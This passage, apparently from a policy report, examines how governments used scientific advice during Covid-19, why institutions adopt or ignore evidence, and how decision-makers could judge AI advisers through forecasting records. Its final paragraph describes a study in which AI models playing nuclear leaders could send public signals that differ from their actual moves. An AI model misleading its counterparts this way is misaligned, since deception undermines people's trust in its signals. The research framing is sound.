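Other critics reject the figure more broadly. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cited a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns had reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. This does not refute the estimate, because an average over many lockdowns is weak evidence of the effect of locking down a week earlier in a rapidly growing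 epidemic. But the true number of lives that could have been saved could be well below 23,000.

Even if the figure is right, it does not measure the harm done by ignoring advice, because SAGE was not recommending a lockdown a week earlier. Ministers who followed its advice perfectly would still have acted too late. They could have done better only by questioning the advice or asking for different work.

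### Clear advice in autumn 2020

By the autumn the scientists no longer recommended a gradual approach. In advice dated 21 September, which the UK government later published, SAGE wrote that only a package of measures would reverse the rise in infections, which might be doubling every seven days. Its shortlist for immediate consideration included a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to return infections to a low level. Another published paper from the same day warned of "catastrophic consequences" if the government did not act.

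The UK government introduced weak restrictions instead, and England's second national lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after the advice. Hallett's Inquiry concluded that a circuit-breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or possibly prevented it. The Welsh Government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers were advised to impose restrictions for six weeks but chose four, starting on 16 October.

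Wales waited 18 days, long enough for infections to grow about sixfold if they double every week, or about 2.4-fold if they double every two weeks. The scientists' own procedures added much less delay. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching a consensus took "at most two calendar days" longer than giving advice without one.

Some ministers may not have understood how harmful waiting was. On 22 July Vallance wrote in a private diary that Johnson had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Vallance wrote these notes under great stress, and told the Inquiry that Johnson's difficulty was not necessarily unique. Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant, said that many ministers lacked confidence that they could understand technical material.

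Ministers also often mistook scenarios for forecasts. A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, such as no new restrictions. In the autumn the government publicly used worst-case scenarios to justify the second lockdown. When deaths turned out lower, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a prediction they had never made. SPI-M-O had tried to prevent such confusion by writing simple explanations and briefing journalists, and it later sent two modellers to work part-time in the Taskforce. Hallett found that misunderstandings still persisted throughout the pandemic.

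Poor understanding of epidemics was one obstacle, and a lack of economic analysis was another. SAGE did not advise on the economy, and the government had no equivalent group of economists. In September a briefing for the Chancellor called a circuit-breaker "catastrophic" and recommended that he "push back strongly", but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. In October Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". The Treasury's chief economic adviser later told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns for reliable modelling, including how people would behave.

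Johnson therefore had warnings of catastrophe on both sides, but a serious analysis of only one. That makes his hesitation easier to understand but does not justify it. Rough figures would have been enough for a useful comparison between a short lockdown in September and a longer one in November, even though nobody could have calculated the economic cost exactly.

### Comparing the four governments

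In autumn 2020, governments' use of SAGE's advice followed a more complicated pattern than the theory of absorptive capacity suggests. Under that theory, governments with more expertise of their own should have made better use of the advice.

| Government | Its own scientific advisers | What it did in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, for England | Chief advisers who led SAGE from January | Weak restrictions, then a national lockdown on 5 November |
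| Wales | Advisory group operating by the end of March | Two-week firebreak, 18 days after advice to do more |
| Northern Ireland | Advisory group from 27 April | Four weeks of restrictions instead of six |
| Scotland | Advisory group from March | Strict local measures, introduced quickly |

The UK government had the closest access to SAGE and still acted late. Wales had nine specialist sub-groups by October, and some of its policy officials attended their meetings, but it also acted late. Scotland acted quickly, although its advisory system was smaller and less established than the UK government's. The Inquiry found that Scotland's local measures slowed the growth in cases enough to avoid a nationwide lockdown that autumn. In the theory's terms, the UK and Welsh governments had considerable potential absorptive capacity but failed to realise it. Northern Ireland started with less expertise,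 but the Inquiry mainly blamed its chaotic decisions that autumn on political divisions among its ministers.

Four cases are too few to show how much expertise matters, especially as the governments also faced different outbreaks and political pressures. According to Nation.Cymru's *Covid deaths in Wales exacerbated by late restrictions, inquiry finds* (2025), Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December, but death rates also depend on people's health and living conditions. Scotland did not always do better, as all four governments failed in late 2020 to act on the more infectious Alpha variant until infections had reached critical levels.

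Governments did seem to learn from experience. When the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, all four governments postponed plans to relax restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first. The Inquiry attributes this to lessons from earlier lockdowns, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's claim that knowledge gained in one period makes learning easier in the next. However, keeping restrictions a little longer is easier than imposing new ones, and vaccines meant the delay would have a lasting benefit.

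### Was SAGE's advice as good as the Inquiry says?

SAGE adopted its consensus approach after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic recommended that governments receive a unified statement of the science. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought SAGE emphasised consensus too much. SAGE's minutes left out minority views, so ministers saw fewer options and could get an impression of groupthink. Another SPI-M-O member said that modellers from two London institutions dominated the group and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. Vallance acknowledged that the organisers tended to choose experts they already knew.

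Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the consensus approach. He argued that if advisers gave the Prime Minister a range of expert opinions, he would ask which one to listen to, and would then rely on a single person's view rather than a view many experts had tested. Hallett largely agreed, but recommended that SAGE's future minutes state how confident the group is, explain the main uncertainties and offer a range of options. Whitty accepted that SAGE should have stated its confidence consistently from the beginning.

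Van-Tam's argument explains why ministers need help weighing different opinions, but it is a weaker reason for leaving disagreements out of the minutes. Vallance and Whitty described the range of opinion in person, but this helped only the people who were in the room or who received a good account of the meeting. Adding a short paragraph on serious disagreements to the minutes would have taken little time.

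Ministers also had access to dissenting scientists. On 20 September 2020, the day before SAGE issued its shortlist, Johnson met critics of lockdown, including Heneghan and Sweden's state epidemiologist. He sought out critics when the advice was unwelcome, but ministers had mostly left the advice unchallenged in early March, when they welcomed it. This is what we would expect from Freedman's argument, and giving ministers more access to critics would not be enough if they consult them only when they dislike the advice.

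Some people dispute that SAGE was right in the autumn. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that official statistics tended to exaggerate the risk from Covid and understate the risks of the measures against it. If that is correct, some of the hesitation was more reasonable than the Inquiry believes. The case for calling the governments slow depends on whether the scientists were broadly right about the danger and on how much harm from restrictions people should accept. The case is stronger for Wales and Northern Ireland, which imposed lockdowns but started late or stopped early, than it would be for a government that had openly decided to tolerate more infections.

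Freedman and Hallett also differ in emphasis on how close ministers should be to their scientists. Freedman wants ministers to discuss advice with scientists as it takes shape, so that the scientists answer the right questions and the ministers understand the assumptions. Hallett wants a protected space for advice and a clear distinction between advisers and decision-makers. Both are possible if ministers explain their goals and question the reasoning but leave the scientific conclusions to the scientists. The improvement after the Taskforce's head began attending SAGE suggests that closer contact is worth some risk of political influence, particularly if the government publishes the advice.

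### The government's response

The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (25 March 2026) acknowledges that the government of the time failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy, and broadly accepts the Inquiry's recommendations. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will have representatives at the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) from the start of an emergency. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, promised to update its register of experts and improve how it selects experts during 2026.

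The government was more cautious about other proposals. Hallett had recommended open calls for experts to join the register, but the government said only that it would explore them as a longer-term ambition. It agreed that openness was important but left future governments to weigh the risks of publishing advice in each emergency.

Most of these changes affect who gives advice and who can see it. The government has also revised its crisis guidance to recommend one cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations. That could clarify who should set objectives, although a strategy committee can still avoid choosing between them. Hallett also suggested training ministers in basic scientific and modelling concepts and giving advisers regular feedback, but neither idea is among the report's 19 formal recommendations. The government says in its response that policy teams will consider the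 report's other findings.

### What this means for advice from AI

An AI adviser could have avoided some of these problems. It can answer at any hour and at any length, so the number of requests would not have overwhelmed it as it did SPI-M-O. It could have modelled strict lockdowns alongside milder measures instead of guessing which ones ministers would consider, and explained doubling times as often as Johnson wanted. Scottish ministers, who could not question SAGE's scientists directly, could have questioned an AI. Northern Ireland would not have had to wait for one scientist to recover from illness.

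Longer and faster answers would also give ministers more to read but no more time to read it. If they received AI advice only through a few trusted officials, those officials could become a bottleneck, as some chief medical officers did.

AI would not have removed the uncertainty of early March 2020. There were too few tests to show how far the virus had spread, so even an honest answer based on the available data might have been wrong. Ministers could easily have asked an AI to look for weaknesses in SAGE's advice, but they could have asked the scientists to do the same, and either way they would have had to want criticism of a plan that suited them.

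An AI cannot set a government's aims. It could show ministers the likely consequences of different aims and press them to choose, which might have helped the Welsh advisers who had little more to go on than "reduce harm". But if ministers refused to choose, the AI would have to assume an aim to recommend anything, much as SAGE did when it recommended gradual measures after its modellers had called that choice political. Ministers could then say they were "following the AI", and voters would find it just as hard to tell who had made the decision.

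Better advice alone would not have brought England's second lockdown forward, because the UK government had SAGE's warning for more than six weeks before the lockdown began. An AI that gave the same warning two days sooner would have helped only if ministers had also decided sooner.

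## Do institutions adopt better evidence when it is offered?

During the pandemic, ministers had to act quickly on evidence that kept changing. Researchers have also studied officials who had more time, simpler choices and evidence of known quality. If these officials also often leave good evidence unused, urgency and uncertainty can't fully explain why it happens.

### Cities that ran their own trials

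*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to government services. Each trial tested a "nudge", a small change to a message, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. The city sent the new version to randomly chosen residents and compared their behaviour with the other participants'. On average, about 15 per cent of people did what the city wanted without the nudge, and the nudge raised that share by 1.9 percentage points.

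The cities were unusually well placed to use the evidence. The messages cost little, and city staff had helped design them and had settled any legal or political objections before the trial. Afterwards the Behavioural Insights Team sent each city a short, non-technical report and presented the results to its leaders. From March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department which messages it had sent since its trial.

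The cities adopted a tested design after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent. They adopted 30 per cent of the designs that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 per cent of the others. Adoption rose from 17 per cent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent for the third with the largest, but this difference could be due to chance.

It mattered far more whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. The table's counts by significance are calculated from the percentages DellaVigna and colleagues report.

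| Type of message | Adopted after a significant improvement | Adopted after other results | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent it | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 14 of 21 |
| New for the trial | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 52 |

City staff made good use of the results when the letter was one they already sent every year, but they nearly always dropped new letters, even those that had worked. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 researchers, officials and others to predict the results. On average, they expected the adoption rate to be 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, but the actual difference was 55 points.

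The gap was about as large for emails as for paper, so printing costs don't explain it. It also remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, so it isn't explained by some cities being better run. They think the main cause is organisational inertia. When a city already sends an annual tax letter, somebody only has to change the wording, but for a new letter, somebody has to decide to send it and find the staff to do so. Consistent with this, cities that didn't adopt a new message sent nothing in its place. However, the cities did not choose at random which messages would be new, so some unmeasured difference between the two types of trial may account for part of the gap.

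Staff correctly remembered what the trial had found in 14 of the 15 cases where they mentioned it, so they had not simply forgotten the results. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city officials what would most help them adopt successful nudges. They rated priority from decision-makers highest, and reminders and stronger evidence lowest. One said that if a manager doesn't expect such work from employees, "it falls off their priority list". In terms of absorptive capacity, the departments had the potential to use what they had learned but often did not use it.

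If the nudges kept working as well as they had in the trials, the cities' choices improved the outcomes they cared about by an average of 0.89 percentage points. Adopting every design with a positive effect would have improved them by 2.70 points. That is more than the 1.78 points the cities would have gained from the same choices if every design had been twice as effective.

An adoption rate of 27 per cent is not unusual. DellaVigna and colleagues collected rates from other studies, including several of private firms.

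| Setting | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Football makers in Pakistan | Making over 1,000 balls with a more efficient technology | 14% |
| Development projects with US government grants | Reaching over a million people | 24% |
| Textile plants in India | Management practices still in use nine years after consultants introduced them | 46% |
| Policy experiments in China | National roll-out after regional trials | 54% |

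These rates are hard to compare, because each study defined adoption differently and some of the innovations may not have been worth adopting. But they give little reason to think that competition makes firms adopt good ideas quickly. Existing routines seem to have mattered for the development projects too. Projects that used an established distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, although they may also have been cheaper.

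### Telling mayors about research

The American officials already knew their results. Many other officials never hear about relevant research. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether telling them about it changes what they do. In 2016 they invited 881 randomly selected mayors, out of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a conference, to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. A local instructor presented the results of earlier trials and showed an example letter. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

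Attending the session raised the use of reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7 per cent among municipalities whose mayors were not invited. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be from about zero to 20 points. Because mayors chose whether to attend, Hjort and colleagues compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who did not attend. The unscaled difference would be only about 4 points.

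This result is encouraging for a single short talk, but most of the municipalities without reminders probably still had none afterwards. The policy was also cheap, easy to carry out and politically harmless. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked equally well. If so, some mayors may have trusted the organisers (a well-known association of municipalities and researchers from prominent universities) rather than judging the research.

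A second experiment gives better evidence that officials care about research findings. Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to estimate how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores, and then offered to sell them the result of a real study. The officials paid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. After seeing a result, they typically moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the study was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

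DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the reminder-letter data to see whether existing routines also mattered in Brazil. In one of their models, the session led about 42 per cent of municipalities that already sent letters to adopt the recommended wording, but only 3 per cent of the others to make a change. A model without this effect also fits the data well, so the Brazilian data offer only weak support for their explanation.

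### How officials weigh a new result

Officials who are willing to learn from evidence may still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. In the main experiment, participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw results from two hypothetical studies and then estimated again. They also assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects to show how sure they were.

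Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with a standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = old variance / (old variance + study variance)

Variance measures uncertainty and equals the square of the standard deviation. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds an increase of 5 points. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k is 0.5 and the official should raise the estimate to 4 points. If the study is less precise, with a standard deviation of 2, k is 0.2 and the official should raise it to 3.4.

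The participants departed from this rule in two ways. They adjusted their estimates more towards results that were better than they had expected than towards results that were worse. They also gave too little weight to how precise a study was, although this effect was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Vivalt and Coville calculated that a typical participant who saw six studies, the usual number for a topic in development economics, would expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of the 4.1 the rule implied. The participant would also be 95 per cent sure of a range 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2. The error in the estimate is small, but the excess confidence could matter more for a decision that is hard to reverse.

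Policymakers were more certain than researchers even though they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville did not find that policymakers used new evidence in a more biased way, but their sample had too few policymakers to detect a modest difference. It is also unclear whether officials generally favour good news, since Hjort and colleagues looked for the same tendency in Brazil and did not find it. The way researchers present their results may be part of the problem. In a follow-up experiment, participants paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a confidence interval, which is the range that probably contains the true effect.

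Vivalt and Coville also let 308 participants divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. When the results shown for cash transfers were one percentage point higher, participants gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Evidence affected decisions in this setting, but these participants were prompted to decide on a form, and somebody else would carry out the decision. The American city officials whose new letter had worked had no such prompt and nobody else to carry out the change.

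### Crowd forecasting in US intelligence

Crowd forecasting, which combines many people's predictions into a single probability, is a closer precedent for strategic advice from AI than letters to taxpayers are. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) studied why American intelligence agencies made so little use of crowd forecasting after spending ten years developing it.

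The agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. Participants traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. A price of 0.6 for a contract that would pay 1 point implied a probability of about 60 per cent. About 4,300 people made around 190,000 forecasts. Between 2010 and 2015 the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also funded a competition to find the best way of combining probabilities that people stated directly. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them into teams and gave more weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

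*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the accuracy of 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with that of the market's forecasts on the same questions. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market translated them into probabilities. The market was more accurate. However, if the analysts misread what a report's writers had meant, this method would count the mistake against the report.

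*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. The figure comes from comparing the Good Judgment Project's best method with the classified prediction market, and part of the gap came from a better way of combining forecasts. Crowd forecasting therefore had a good record, though not as good as its admirers sometimes claim.

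Analysts hardly used the prediction market. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that its forecasts had appeared in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts made with the Good Judgment Project's method into a finished report. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior policymakers, ran the market for a while and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mission, and the funding ended in 2020.

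Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, including analysts, ambassadors and former senior officials, and sorted their explanations into five categories. Many interviewees gave more than one explanation.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
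| People not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Some analysts had reasons to avoid the forecasts. The prediction market gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. It could also record who had been wrong. No single agency was responsible for getting analysts to use the market, and one interviewee said that sharing the responsibility left no one responsible.

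Policymakers more reasonably questioned whether the forecasts were useful. One interviewee said that most major decisions do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 per cent. Another thought the designers had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful", because they chose questions with measurable answers over the ones policymakers faced. This is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but it doesn't justify ignoring all of them. A government that would evacuate an embassy at a 30 per cent risk of attack needs to know whether the risk is 20 or 40 per cent.

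Crowd forecasters had the kind of checkable record that MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped would earn trust for AI, but nearly half the interviewees thought ignorance of that record was a major obstacle. One former analyst, who had assumed the participants were bored colleagues without a real job, said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all."

The low figure for transparency may be misleading. Samotin and colleagues based the categories mainly on answers to a question about how to turn future forecasting projects into permanent programmes, so interviewees were thinking about what would keep a project running. When asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most wanted an explanation of the method. One said that policymakers struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them. Samotin and colleagues also found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting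 projects, so the sample was not random.

Many interviewees thought a powerful supporter would solve much of the problem, because analysts would have a reason to include the crowd's forecast if a senior official asked to see it. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, while others feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. Four years after the market closed, *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) still recommended that the intelligence agencies adopt crowd forecasting.

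Unlike the market, an AI adviser could explain how a probability affects the decision, which might overcome much of the lack of interest. But experts might still feel threatened by it, and the institution would still need to make an office responsible for putting the AI's advice into reports.

### Would much better advice be harder to ignore?

These cases suggest that officials sometimes use good evidence when it is cheap, simple and easy to fit into something they already do. Better evidence made the most difference where a routine already existed. When American cities tested new designs for a message they already sent, they adopted 90 per cent of the designs that significantly improved it and 45 per cent of the others. For messages they had not sent before, a design's success made no visible difference to whether they adopted it.

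One reply is that these improvements were small. A city loses little by ignoring a slightly better letter, so its officials may sensibly spend their time on something else. Advice that could prevent a war would be much harder to ignore. The American data provide some support for this view. With all their controls included, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that an extra 10 percentage points of effectiveness raised the chance of adoption by 23 points, but the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 13 points. Two of the new messages had effects of more than 20 points, around ten times the average, and the cities adopted neither.

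The agencies let the crowd forecasting market close even though better forecasts could have been very valuable. Turan and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who argued that making forecasts of individual strategies one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions of dollars, given what the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost. This is a rough guess, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the benefit would be hundreds of millions of dollars.

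The reply is more convincing about attention. City officials said they most needed priority from decision-makers, and the interviewees in Washington wanted a senior champion. Advice about a possible war would get a leader's attention without either. But the UK's leaders were paying close attention to Covid-19 in September 2020 and still took more than six weeks to begin a lockdown. Strategic advice is also far more expensive and controversial to carry out than a new letter, and governments seldom have a routine for it. The greater benefits of much better advice would have to outweigh these obstacles too.

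Officials would also have to know that the advice was much better. The American cities could measure how well each letter worked before deciding whether to keep it, but governments can rarely test strategic advice before acting on it.

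## Can decision-makers judge AI advice they could not have produced?

When officials can't test advice, they have to judge the adviser instead. A finance minister who could not have designed a tax reform can't check it by redoing the work, but still has to decide whom to believe when two advisers recommend opposite reforms. Plato raised the same difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

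*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks when a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another. A novice here has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to settle the dispute, and no time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as necessarily blind. Goldman replies that people who lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. They can look for such reasons in the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' ability (including credentials), and the experts' interests, biases and track records.

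### Arguments and agreement

An outsider can check some of the claims in an expert's argument. A health minister, for example, can confirm how many schools a closure would affect, but can't assess an estimate of how quickly pupils infect each other. An adviser who gets the checkable claims wrong deserves less trust, although getting them right doesn't show that the other claims are right.

Goldman suggests that novices can also watch how experts handle each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether any single answer is correct. Speed and polish are less reliable signs, because a witness can be coached to answer quickly and smoothly.

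A minister could easily have two AI advisers debate each other for as long as the minister cared to read. But language models can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so a full set of replies is weaker evidence of expertise when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. The more persuasive model may also win the debate even if it is wrong.

The minister could instead ask ten AI models and follow the majority. Goldman shows why this works only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Let C be a claim, such as that a treaty will hold, and let A and B mean that the first and second adviser endorse it. The strength of the evidence from both endorsements is

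P(A and B | C) / P(A and B | not C) = [P(A | C) / P(A | not C)] × [P(B | A, C) / P(B | A, not C)]

The first bracket is the evidence from the first adviser, and the second bracket is what the second adviser adds. If the second adviser is as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and the extra endorsement adds no evidence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the minister initially thinks the treaty is as likely to hold as to fail. Each adviser endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. One adviser's endorsement of the claim that the treaty will hold raises the minister's confidence in it from 50 to 80 per cent, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 94 per cent. If the second adviser copies the first, the minister's confidence should stay at 80 per cent. If the second adviser agrees with 90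 per cent of the first one's correct endorsements and 70 per cent of its mistaken ones, the second endorsement raises confidence only to 84 per cent.

Different AI models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they probably share many mistakes, and ten models that agree may provide little more evidence than one. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's principle that an expert's followers never add evidence by agreeing with the expert, and thinks the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle certainly fails when the novice doesn't know how reliable the expert is. If well-informed people have chosen to follow an expert, their choice may be a sign that the expert is good. A minister could therefore learn something from which AI model tax specialists prefer, but nothing from asking the same model ten times.

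### Credentials and interests

A novice can learn from degrees and professional licences that other experts have approved someone's training. The nearest equivalents for AI are benchmark scores and evaluators' reports. These are better than human credentials in one respect, because evaluators can give every model the same exam. But most exams need questions with known answers, and a model that does well on those may still be poor at choosing between two treaties.

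Human specialists can also assess an AI adviser's work directly, if they understand it. When the advice is beyond their understanding, they are novices too, although better informed than the minister.

Novices can often find out who has an interest in a conclusion. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An honest AI adviser would not slant its advice to please its developer, but the developer still has an interest in how people rate the adviser. A minister should therefore give more weight to evaluations that the developer did not pay for. Knowing about developers' interests is less useful for choosing between AI advisers, because every developer wants to sell its own.

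### How long a track record takes

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, a customer who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repaired machine works again, and that it does so sooner than machines left unrepaired. An expert who repeatedly answers questions with many possible answers correctly is unlikely to have been guessing.

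Decision-makers can rarely judge strategic advice by its results. The results may come years later, after the adviser and the minister have both left. Governments make few large decisions, and these differ so much that success with a trade agreement is weak evidence of how an adviser would handle an epidemic. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had rejected the advice. The Covid-19 Inquiry had to rely on a model to estimate how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, and critics still dispute the figure.

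Even if every decision had a clear result, a record would take a long time to build. Suppose one adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases needed from each to tell them apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two advisers' accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits to 5 per cent the risk of finding a difference between equally good advisers, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracy rates of 0.8 and 0.7, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 cases. A government that made twelve large decisions a year would need about 24 years to reach that number.

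| Accuracy of the two advisers | Cases needed from each | Years at twelve decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 29 | 2.4 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 5 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 24 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,091 | 91 |

A government could therefore recognise a very poor adviser within a few years but might never distinguish a good one from a slightly better one. The comparison takes fewer decisions if both advise on the same ones and make many of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where the weaker adviser is right only when the stronger one is too, about 80 decisions are enough, which still takes more than six years.

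No AI model will stay in use for 24 years. Researchers were testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A new version may be better than the old one, but the old version's record doesn't show how much better, or whether the new version has weaknesses the old one didn't.

These calculations use a scientist's standard of proof, which is stricter than a minister needs to choose between two advisers. After twelve shared decisions, if the two make their mistakes independently, the 80 per cent adviser has a 63 per cent chance of being ahead, 16 per cent of being level and 21 per cent of being behind. It is therefore sensible to follow the adviser with the better record. But the minister would have much less reason to stake an irreversible decision on that adviser, because twelve decisions leave its true accuracy very uncertain.

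### Forecasts as a faster test

Short-range forecasts provide cases much faster. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots. Its spring 2026 season had 297 scored questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Our hypothetical government would need about 24 years to collect that many cases.

Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average difference per question, where a negative score means the professionals did better.

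| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The teams may still have differed in ability. The figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could have been around 6 points better. Professionals held the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the previous season.

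Wilson's results also support Goldman's doubts about counting opinions. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots. A minister who averaged every available AI model would have done worse than one who used past results to choose a few.

Other comparisons also put AI close to the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which people also enter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using the institute's own benchmark.

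A good forecasting score can still be misleading. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than that price, and that none beat it after allowing for the number of tests. An adviser could therefore have earned an excellent record on these questions by copying the price, without telling a minister anything beyond the price itself.

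A forecaster's success rate also depends on how hard the questions are. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so a success rate means little unless forecasters answer the same questions. A government comparing AI advisers should give them identical questions, preferably ones without a market price they could copy.

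The questions could come from the government's own decisions. If a minister were considering a treaty, each adviser could predict whether the other side would admit inspectors by June or how its parliament would vote. If each adviser made 25 forecasts for each of twelve decisions a year, the government would collect 300 a year from each. These forecasts would not be independent, because an adviser that misjudged the other side would probably get several wrong. If the correlation within each decision were 0.2, 25 forecasts would carry as much information as about 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or 4.3, independent ones. The government could then distinguish the 80 per cent adviser from the 70 per cent adviser in under six years instead of 24.

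A minister might ask what will happen if the government signs a treaty and what will happen if it refuses, but only one of those forecasts can be checked against what happens. Over many decisions, the government learns how well its advisers predict the effects of the options it chooses, but little about how well they predict the effects of those it rejects.

Being good at forecasting doesn't necessarily make someone good at strategy either. A strategist also has to think of good options, anticipate how opponents will respond to them, and decide which risks are worth taking for which goals. Someone could correctly predict that negotiations would fail without knowing how to save them.

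### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence of a gap between forecasting and strategy. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see, with nuclear war at 1,000 points.

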